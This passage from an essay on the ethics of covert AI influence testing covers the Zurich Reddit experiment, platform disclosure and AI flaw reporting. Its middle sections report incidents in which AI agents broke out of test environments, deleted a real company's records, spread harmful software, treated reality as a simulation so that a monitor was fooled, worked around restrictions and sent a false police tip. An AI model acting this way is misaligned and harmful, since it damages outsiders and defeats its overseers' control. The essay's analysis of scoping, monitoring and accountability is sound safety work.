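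In the Reddit experiment, by contrast, members heard only on 26 April 2025, weeks after the moderators did. A member who had argued with one of the accounts the previous November therefore waited about five months to find out. Most of that delay occurred because the researchers kept the experiment running, but the last few weeks also show a weakness in relying on moderators to tell members, since the moderators had a complaint to pursue and nobody had agreed on a date for disclosure.

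### What the platforms did with NATO StratCom's results

At the end of its 2025 test of purchased engagement, NATO StratCom asked the platforms for their views on the findings. Only TikTok replied. It agreed to a discussion, described its policies and detection systems, and cited the centre's figures as evidence that it had improved.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that they also showed TikTok a sample of the posts for which they had bought fake engagement. The fake activity disappeared from those posts but stayed on the posts they hadn't shown to TikTok. This suggests that TikTok removed the activity it was shown without fixing the flaw that allowed it.

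TikTok might reply that it needs evidence about a particular post before it removes anything, and that a more general filter would catch innocent users. The episode is still a good reason for researchers to show a platform only part of their sample at first, so that they can use the rest to check whether it fixed the problem or only removed the examples. The withheld fakes will stay online a little longer, but this matters less for likes on a dull post than for lies about a road.

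Reporting accounts in the ordinary way achieved little on most platforms. The researchers reported a sample of fake accounts five weeks after the purchase and checked them five days later. VKontakte had removed 2 percent of them and X had removed 2.5 percent, although both had removed most of the test's fake accounts on their own. Perhaps the accounts in the sample were harder to identify, and five days isn't long. Even so, researchers can't assume that a platform will act on what they submit through its report button.

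A software company that ignores Project Zero knows that the details will appear on a set date and that its customers will read them. The six platforms that didn't reply to NATO StratCom had less to lose. The purchased likes were on posts the researchers had made themselves, so no user had been robbed, and anyone in the business already knew that such likes were for sale. A publication date still keeps a platform from delaying the report by not answering, but it probably won't make the platform act as quickly as a software company would.

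### Should the Reddit results have been published?

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView wanted the University of Zurich to block publication of its researchers' results. The university refused, partly because it lacked the authority to block them, according to Retraction Watch. It later told 404 Media that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

By then the draft was already public. The researchers withdrew access to their online copy, but Retraction Watch linked to one it had downloaded. So the decision kept the results out of a journal and the researchers from getting credit for them, but anyone could still find out how well the accounts had performed.

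The best argument for publishing is that withholding the results can't give members back the time they spent arguing with a machine, and it may lead another team to repeat the experiment because the first one left no reliable answer. The researchers also argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation. Peer review could have improved the findings too. Reviewers would presumably have asked whether leaving out the deleted posts, more than half of the total, had skewed the results, which the draft's readers may not think to ask.

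The moderators' main argument against publication was that they feared it would encourage more unethical studies of online communities, The Decoder reports. If journals accept improper studies whenever the results are interesting, a researcher who expects interesting results has a reason not to ask for permission. In a related context, Shevlane and Dafoe usefully advise asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. Publishing a single improper study may do more good than harm even if a general policy of accepting such studies would do more harm than good.

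The members also have a claim. They never agreed to provide data, and publication would use their conversations again after many of them objected to the first use.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. The moderators' argument is strongest against rewarding the researchers with a publication, while the researchers' argument supports releasing the information, which doesn't require their names on a journal article. The university could have released a short technical account, without quotations from members, that described the breach as plainly as the results. Jaidka and Ahmed's study of the released comments comes close to this, since the original researchers didn't do the analysis and the moderators chose to release the archive.

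That solution still leaves some incentive, because a researcher may care more about influence than credit, but a university can deal with that by disciplining the researcher. Suppressing a finding is a poor substitute for discipline, especially when the finding concerns a public danger and a draft is already circulating.

### Flaws in the AI models themselves

An influence test can also expose a flaw in the model that writes the posts. The Zurich researchers told their model, falsely, that Reddit users had consented to profiling. If this false claim makes a model more willing to profile strangers, its developer should know, and so should other developers, because the same claim may work on their models.

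Researchers often have no good way to report flaws to AI developers. According to Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, many don't report AI flaws at all, or tell only one developer. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a new reporting system. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, says it would have researchers use a standard report form and follow good-faith rules, such as protecting privacy and doing no harm to users. According to MIT News, large AI companies would also provide infrastructure for outsiders to disclose flaws, and a shared system would notify other providers of each flaw.

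A coordination centre could label reports so that organisations can subscribe to the ones relevant to them, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report labelled with the name of one of its models, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity.

A year later, some of the same researchers compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little sign that developers shared reports with their competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

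Longpre and colleagues built a system of their own, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. It has six required fields, and the first answers determine which other questions appear. The reporter can then send a single report to many developers, security agencies and flaw databases, or download it without sending it to anyone. By default the system keeps no copy, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone hoping to steal a list of unfixed flaws. When it launched in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

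Each additional recipient might leak the report. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties for this reason, and because it has seen sharing slow down fixes. CERT/CC shares more widely, with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. For a flaw in six developers' models, CERT/CC's approach seems better, because a report to only one of them would not alert the other five.

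It is harder to say how long developers should have before a flaw is made public. Sinha and colleagues observe that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and suggest that these may need longer deadlines and the involvement of more parties. Project Zero and Anthropic, meanwhile, are shortening their deadlines for software flaws. In the worked comparison, a long wait makes sense for a trick that few attackers know, but much less sense for one already on social media. Longpre and colleagues say that people post many of the methods for getting around a model's safeguards there.

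If the university group found such a trick while preparing its fifty accounts, it could report the trick to several developers at once through FLARE-AI. The forum's moderators don't receive FLARE-AI reports, so the group would still have to write to them directly.

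## AI agents as testers: who answers for an action out of scope

The university group may also have to report actions it never intended. An AI agent chooses its own next steps, so it can go outside a test's scope without anyone in the group deciding that it should, and the group may find out only by reading the agent's logs.

An agent gets its permission indirectly, through the people who plan the test and write its prompt. Suppose the city's auditor allows the group to submit fifty false responses to the road consultation by Friday, as long as it contacts no residents. The group's leader copies this into a plan. A student uses the plan to write a prompt for the agent to submit convincing objections through the consultation website, but leaves out the rule about residents because it seems too obvious to mention. The agent then finds a comment page on the same website and starts arguing with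 a resident about bus lanes. It has broken the auditor's rule, although nobody in the chain disobeyed an instruction.

Each party in this chain can pass on all or part of the permission it received, but no more. The auditor never allowed the group to argue with residents, so the group couldn't have allowed the agent to do it, whatever the prompt left out. The Iowa courthouse testers' permission was also unclear, but they carried a letter with phone numbers and waited for the police when the alarm went off. An agent facing an unclear case will often pick an answer and carry on without checking.

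### Stating, understanding and enforcing a limit

To limit an agent, somebody has to state the limit, the agent has to understand how it applies to the page it is looking at, and something outside the agent has to enforce it when the agent gets it wrong. For example, an agent told to use only a consultation website might mistake a linked residents' forum for part of that website. A network filter that blocks every other address will keep the agent off the forum anyway, but it won't stop the agent from arguing with residents on the consultation website itself.

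Several accidents in 2026 show what happens when one or more of these is missing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organisations. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September.

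All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the model could reach the company's systems. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* notes that an agent can "mistake ability for permission". When Anthropic re-ran parts of these transcripts with added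 signs that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so a sentence or two about scope might have prevented the worst of these actions.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. In re-runs, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

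An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

### Anthropic's two explanations

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. By Anthropic's account, the models attacked real systems because the prompts had led them to believe everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped without being told to.

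By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its second report attributes the models' behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence to justify carrying on, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its main evidence was what they had written. When it re-ran the reassuring case from different points, the research model usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

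The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the explanations call for different precautions. If the setup was the only problem, researchers can fix it by closing the connection. If models also reason their way past limits, a test on a real forum is risky, because researchers can't close the connection there.

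The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

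Newer models do better. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The models were tested without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an agent writing forum posts would act out of scope. They do suggest that researchers can't just wait for a better model.

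Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own products. The company has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gets access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

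### A false tip to the police

The security incidents involved breaking into computers, which an influence test normally doesn't. A later case is much closer to the road consultation, because the agent only had to fill in a public form.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

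Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions protects people only from the actions its writers thought of. "Destructive" is also a poor word for a limit, because a false witness statement could waste a week of a detective's time without damaging the website. An instruction to read pages and submit nothing would have been shorter and safer.

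Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable". The good outcome depended on how the website sorted its tips and had little to do with Anthropic.

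The delay also exposes a gap in ordinary disclosure rules. Their deadlines run from when a researcher finds something, so if nobody reads an agent's logs, an incident can go unreported for months without anyone breaking the rules. In the July cases, Anthropic notified the affected organisations within three days of identifying the incidents, but the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

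Anthropic disclosed the false tip on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data. Some involved the websites of federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

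### Writing a scope for an agent

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

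An instruction that limits an agent's actions is safer than a claim about the test's setting, because the claim gives the agent no guidance if it turns out to be false, and may even encourage it to treat real things as pretend. For example, an agent running an influence test might be told that "everyone on this forum has agreed to take part." If a newcomer then joins without agreeing, the agent may still try to influence her with a sad story. The instruction "reply only to the accounts on this list" would exclude her.

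Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task is possible before they assign it, because agents that get stuck look for other ways to succeed. If the group tells an agent to submit fifty objections to the council and the consultation website goes down, the agent might email the councillors instead. The prompt should therefore specify what counts as finishing, and tell the agent to stop and report if it can't finish.

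By default, Anthropic wants cyber tests to run without internet access, and wants this checked before each evaluation. A test on a live forum can't meet that standard, but the group running it can block every address except the forum's and the model's, and give the agents no email account. The group should first try these restrictions on a closed copy of the forum, with an agent assigned to look for a way around them and report any it finds.

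### Approval, logs and a way to stop

A network filter can't detect whether a permitted account is about to post a forbidden story. A person has to read each post before it goes up, and the agent shouldn't be able to bypass that review. In October Anthropic also reported that a model had submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. It would be safer to let the agent only write drafts and have a separate program post the ones a person has approved.

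Checking all 1,783 of the Zurich researchers' Reddit comments before they were posted would have been tedious but possible. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 150 hours, or 75 minutes on a day with 15 comments. One objection is that waiting for approval would make the test less realistic, because real attackers don't do it, but the researchers' accounts already waited before replying.

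If fifty accounts each post twice a day, reading the posts would take more than eight hours a day, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training tasks, where people sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. If the group can't find enough careful readers, it should post less.

An automated monitor can compare each action with the written scope, block violations and alert a person. It shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation of its actions. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviours.

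The group also needs a log of every prompt, draft, approval and post, with times and account names. Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents because it had kept transcripts, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of them, and its first search in July missed the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no further case as serious. A university group with fifty accounts has much less to review and could read its log every evening.

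A person must be able to halt every account at once, at any hour, because agents also run outside office hours. The runs in the four security incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 model had no working way to abort its task, and it ended up attacking outsiders. Halting the accounts leaves their posts online, so the group also needs a way to remove or label those posts.

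### Tracing an agent to its operator

Suppose one of the group's agents gets past all this and begins pestering a resident. She can see the account's name and messages, but not who runs it. The company that hosts the AI model has a record of the group's account and everything the model read and wrote, but it doesn't know that a resident is complaining. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap. One of its examples is the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test, but nobody could name the source until the two investigations connected.

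Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match an agent's activity to the model host's records. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a reply to the account. It then asks the host to search its logs for that code within a short period. A match identifies the session and the customer's account, and the host can warn the customer or shut the agent down. In their experiments, this worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide.

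A dishonest operator could remove the code by having software rewrite each message before the model sees it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues build the signal from things the agent needs to do its job, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. Removing these would also make the agent worse at its task.

The method is limited against influence operations because it doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines. It also depends on hosts keeping logs and cooperating, and on getting the agent to read the signal. The Philadelphia police, for instance, would have needed a distinctive text on their page before the model visited it. The method also lets an authority identify who is behind an anonymous account, which some governments would want to do to their critics. Chocron and colleagues restrict requests to authorized bodies with a legitimate basis and have the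 host record them for audit, but these safeguards protect people only if whoever decides which bodies are authorized is honest.

Researchers acting in good faith shouldn't make anyone trace their fake accounts to find out who is responsible. They can't put their names on the accounts without spoiling the test, but they can leave a list of the accounts, and a phone number that someone will answer, with the city's auditor or the platform. If the platform doesn't know about the test, they can give the list to the company that hosts the model, since a trace would lead there anyway.

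### The EU inquiries

The European Union may soon have to decide part of what an operator owes once it has been identified. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring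 of how people use models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could turn its inquiries into formal proceedings that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (both accounts are in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

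The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that both incidents happened during testing, so the Commission cannot act on them. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption has a good reason behind it, since developers often have to test for a dangerous ability to learn that it exists. If an accident could cancel the exemption afterwards, developers could not know in advance whether they were covered, and some might test less. But this reasoning is much more convincing for research that stays in the laboratory. The company that shared a name with a fictional target had not agreed to take part in any research, and it is hard to see why the purpose of the exercise should reduce what its developer owed to outsiders.

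The university group only rents a model, so these duties for developers probably wouldn't apply to it. It would still be unwise to assume that calling the work "research" excuses it, because the group would be deliberately sending its agents to outsiders, whom Anthropic's models reached by accident.

### Does the agent's mistake excuse the operator?

Chocron and colleagues separate an operator's intent from the operator's responsibility. They call an operator who meant no harm "benign", but that operator may still have to answer for what the agent did.

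There is a fair case for leniency. Anthropic tested its models before release, and the tests didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It then searched for incidents, found some that two of its victims hadn't noticed, and told them. If regulators punish a company heavily for this, others may decide not to look for such incidents. An operator also has less control over an agent than over an ordinary program, because an agent may act differently each time it runs.

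An agent's mistake is a reason to punish its operator less, but the company whose records the agent deleted has lost the same records whether the model misread a name or a person chose the target. Someone has to tell the company, help it recover and pay for the damage. The agent can't, so if its mistake also excuses the operator from these duties, the company has to pay for damage caused by someone else's experiment.

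Blame should depend on how much care the operator took. A group has a decent excuse for an agent's strange behavior if it wrote down the limits, blocked other websites, approved each post and halted the test within minutes, but not if it just gave the agent a goal and left it unsupervised. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research works in roughly the same way, since it considers whether researchers designed their work to avoid harm. Surprise is also becoming a weaker excuse. In January 2026 few researchers would have expected an agent to attack a company because of its name, but anyone who runs such a test now has had plenty of warning.

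Several parties often contribute to a mistake. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and Anthropic approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good rule for dealing with outsiders, though Anthropic wasn't admitting sole fault. If one of the group's agents sends a newspaper a letter from an invented resident, the editor shouldn't have to work out whether the student, the model's developer or the maker of the browser software was to blame. The group started the agent, so the group should ring the editor, and it can argue with its suppliers afterwards.

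## Necessity: whether a live, uninvited test is justified

A group that never runs a live test never has to ring the editor. Researchers who go ahead without the owner's agreement usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Attackers already do this.
2. Owners have reasons not to look for the weakness, or not to publish what they find.
3. Only a live test can show the weakness.
4. The test does little harm.
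5. The result leads to a remedy.

If all five premises are true, forbidding the test spares people a mild imitation of an attack but leaves them open to a real one. Each premise is true of some tests, but it is hard to find a test for which all five are true.

### What attackers do and owners hide

Attackers use the cruder methods, but Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that they yet run fully autonomous groups of agents at scale. Even where attacks are common, they don't give researchers permission to run their own, just as burglaries don't entitle a locksmith to enter a stranger's house to test the lock. If real operations are already under way, researchers could study those without deceiving anyone, although they would miss any that haven't been detected.

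Platform owners do run tests, but mostly for themselves. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms routinely experiment on their users without disclosing it, and work with outside academics only rarely and selectively. Some also obstruct outside researchers. Tech Policy Press describes a European Commission decision that X had unlawfully restricted research on its public data, partly through its access fees.

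A city's auditor can approve a test that officials would rather avoid, but a private platform may have no one who can do the same. The argument that a test must be uninvited because the owner would refuse is therefore fairly strong when a platform has already turned researchers away, but weak when nobody has asked.

### Alternatives to a live test

No alternative is as realistic as a live test, so it is more useful to ask what each one measures, what it misses and whose agreement it needs. Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare the main ones, though they do so from the researcher's point of view and leave participants' welfare aside. Three of them are easy to summarise:

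| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey showing sample posts | What people say they believe or would share | What they do in their own feeds, among people they know | Participants |
| Browser extension that changes how a real site looks | What people click, share and write on that site | People who won't install it, and how the platform ranks or removes posts | Participants |
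| Experiment that the platform runs | What users do when the platform itself changes | Questions the company doesn't want answered | The company, which seldom tells users |

None of these reproduces a month of conversation with fake members. Several other methods come closer.

### A private server

Researchers can build their own forum and invite people to it. *AI Among Us*, a 2024 paper from the University of Notre Dame, describes an early example. The researchers ran a private server using Mastodon, an open-source social network, where volunteers discussed politics with AI bots. Each of the three rounds lasted four days and used a different model (GPT-4, Llama 2, then Claude 2), and the bots had ten personas. Participants knew some accounts were bots and tried to identify them after each round. They were wrong 58 percent of the time, and the choice of model made little difference.

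Those models are long out of date, and today's are presumably harder to spot. The study measured whether people can find bots when they are looking for them, not whether the bots changed anyone's opinion. The 58 percent figure also combines two errors, missing a bot and mistaking a person for one, and both harm a forum. But the researchers needed only the participants' consent, because they used their own server.

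People who have been warned about bots should be at least as good at spotting them as people who suspect nothing. If people who were warned still miss them, researchers have little need to deceive a real forum to show that AI accounts can pass for human.

A larger study can do without conversation. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,000 participants tried to tell bot posts from human ones in discussion threads.

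### A simulated public

A simulation needs no human participants. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns on an artificial social network. Each campaign has ten phases, including studying the audience, designing a message, amplifying it, adapting, and evaluating the result. AI models play both the ordinary users, called civilians, and the operators who try to influence them. A separate AI manager advises the operators privately.

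The researchers ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each of two campaign designs. Every simulation had 10,000 civilians, and one in each pair also had 1,000 operators and the manager. The researchers measured a campaign's effect as how much further the civilians' average score moved in the intended direction than in the matching run without operators.

One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and raised them by 0.130 and 0.132 points respectively on a scale from 0 to 10. The other reduced trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three effects were statistically significant, but that only means the simulator behaved consistently. Olejnik and colleagues say the results don't estimate persuasion in the real world.

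The reason is in the formula for changing a civilian's mind. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, the simulator changes the civilian's score by

*p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

An AI judge rates how persuasive the post is (*p*), which way it points (*d*) and how sure the judge is of that direction (*γ*). The other terms are the civilian's trust in the source (*τ*), the weight given to that civilian's updates (*u*), a discount for seeing the same post again (*r*), and an update rate for the topic (*λ*).

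If *p* is 0.6, *τ* is 0.5, *λ* is 0.1, *γ* is 0.8 and the rest are 1, the post moves the civilian by 0.024, from 5 to 5.024. If the researchers had set *λ* at 0.2, it would have moved the civilian twice as far. So a simulation can show what follows from assumptions about persuasion, but not whether they are right.

The scale also differs from that of most tests. A similar campaign on r/ChangeMyView, with one operator for every ten civilians, would need nearly 400,000 fake accounts, whereas the Zurich team had 34.

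AI stand-ins may also be poor substitutes for forum members. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared AI-written group discussions with real Reddit threads often found the AI ones too polite and formal, lacking in personal stories and too ready to agree. Stand-ins that agree too readily could make a campaign look more effective than it would be. But *The Collective Turing Test* also concludes that AI agents can imitate human dialogue convincingly, so the problem may shrink.

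Simulation is still useful for rehearsing a test. Researchers know which accounts are fake and can trace every exposure, so they can check whether a detection method finds a coordinated campaign. The university group could also use a simulation to find out, without harming any resident, that its agents tend to invent bereavements.

### An open platform

Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose experiments with volunteers on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, as an option between a laboratory study and a covert test. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, so outsiders can build their own apps, feeds and labelling services for it. Researchers can therefore change what volunteers see on a real network without asking the company to approve each experiment, though they still have to follow its terms and developer rules.

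Their worked example, which is a design and not a completed study, asks whether warning labels make people less likely to share misinformation. The researchers would:

- register their plan in advance and get approval from an ethics board;
- modify a copy of Bluesky's app and write a service that labels misleading posts;
- give volunteers an information sheet, obtain their consent, have them fill in a questionnaire and help them install the app;
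- show the labels to some volunteers and not others, while recording what they read, scroll past and try to share;
- debrief everyone afterwards and correct any deception.

The app would protect people who hadn't volunteered. If a participant shared a misleading post, the app would show it as shared but wouldn't send it to the network. It would also hide participants' new posts from outsiders.

The same design could test an influence operation. Volunteers would agree in advance to being shown posts that might be fake, and the app would then add AI-written posts that nobody else could see. Researchers could measure whether volunteers read, answered or tried to share these posts, and use a second questionnaire to ask what they believed.

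This would miss anything that depends on people outside the study. The fake posts couldn't spread through a community, moderators couldn't remove them, and Bluesky's defences would never encounter them. Participants might also notice that none of their friends replied any more. The volunteers may not resemble other users either, and some would be new to Bluesky. Condom-Tibau and colleagues admit that such experiments take a lot of technical skill, so a small research group might find it much easier to run fifty fake accounts.

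### Platform records under EU law

Researchers may not need an experiment if the platform already has data that would answer their question. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include harm to elections and public debate.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describes two kinds of access to platform data. Researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see on the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and ask only for what they need. Researchers who want non-public data must also belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge.

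A national regulator decides on requests for non-public data, normally within 80 working days. If it approves one, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial sensitivity isn't automatically a reason to refuse. The conditions don't include individual users' consent. Most of the decisions fall to Ireland's regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

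For an influence study, a platform's non-public records could be better than a live test in some ways. They might show how many fake accounts the platform removed, how long each lasted and how many people saw its posts. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own experiments, which could answer questions about cause and effect without a new experiment.

But records can't reveal fake accounts that the platform never recognised, or what readers came to believe. Access to data also doesn't include permission to post anything, and the law doesn't cover a council's consultation website or a small residents' forum.

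So far the system for non-public data has produced very little. Applications opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference talk that regulators had still approved none by mid-September. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own request.

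Access to public data depends heavily on the company. Bruns also reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. The Commission has since accepted X's plan to comply and given the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported in July.

A defender of live tests can fairly object that this alternative doesn't count if nobody can use it. The Zurich team certainly couldn't have used it, because the Commission brought Reddit under these rules only on 31 August 2026 (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Reddit has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, 2026). Future researchers will have a weaker excuse if regulators start approving requests.

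### What the Reddit experiment added

The Zurich experiment seems to have an advantage over the alternatives because it used a real forum whose members had no warning. But a delta, the forum's award for a changed mind, is a doubtful measure of belief. It can mark a small concession, and a poster may give one to be gracious. Nobody asked the posters a week later what they thought. Kalla's trial of covert chatbots measured political views directly and found little effect after eight weeks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they covered different subjects and kinds of conversation, but a trial like Kalla's is much better evidence about belief.

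The comparison with human commenters is weak too. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but not to human commenters. Each AI reply was also the best of 16 drafts, and few people write that many drafts of a Reddit comment.

Some of the posters may not have been human. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that automated agents may interact with one another on platforms like this, and the researchers' own accounts show that an ordinary-looking profile doesn't prove a poster is human. Any bots among the posters could have awarded deltas to human commenters too, so their presence alone wouldn't explain why the AI accounts did better. It could explain the difference if bots are more easily persuaded by other bots than by humans, which the experiment can't rule out.

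Outsiders can't fix these problems by reanalyzing the released comments. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the archive doesn't identify which model or experimental condition produced each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether profiling the posters helped.

The experiment's best claim is that members who had no reason to expect AI accounts didn't publicly object to them. A test on a private server can't show that, because its participants know about the bots. Still, silence is weak evidence, since a member who suspects a bot may stop replying. A forum that had agreed to a covert test could have provided nearly the same evidence.

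The experiment also showed that Reddit could catch most of the accounts. A live test is hardest to replace for this kind of result, because outsiders can't copy a platform's private filters into a simulation and the platform's records don't count the accounts it missed. But researchers can test the filters without posing as rape survivors, or even having anyone read the posts. NATO StratCom learned a great deal about platforms' defences from fake likes on dull posts it had written itself.

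### Harm and remedy

The case for live testing is strongest for software, which can also be tested with nearly no harm. The case is weaker for tests of persuasion, which do more harm.

In a persuasion test, the result researchers measure is often the harm itself. If fifty false accounts change few minds about a road, they have done little damage, but a researcher who was confident of that beforehand would have had little reason to run the test. If the accounts change many minds, researchers have learned something important by misleading many residents just before a vote.

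Researchers could reduce harm by choosing a trivial subject, such as whether tomatoes belong in fruit salad, where a false belief would do little damage. The results would be less informative about subjects like roads or elections, where people have stronger opinions and more to lose. The test would also still damage trust when members learned that the arguments had come from AI agents.

Finally, the test has to lead to a remedy. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that improvements to closed platforms have depended on companies choosing to adopt researchers' findings. On an open platform, researchers can release an improved feed or labelling service, and users can adopt it without waiting for the company.

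European law may also make it harder for large closed platforms to ignore reported failures. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that these platforms must assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, and that the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. A regulator could therefore use evidence of a well-documented failure even if the platform dislikes it. But the regulator can use evidence from an invited test just as well.

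Before it creates any fake residents, the university group could ask the council what it would do if it learned that fifty responses to a consultation were false. Any resident might ask that, so the question needn't reveal the test. If the council says it would check addresses, the group can ask why it doesn't do so now. If the council says it would change nothing, a successful test probably won't fix the consultation, and residents will have spent time arguing with fifty fake people only so that the group could write a paper.
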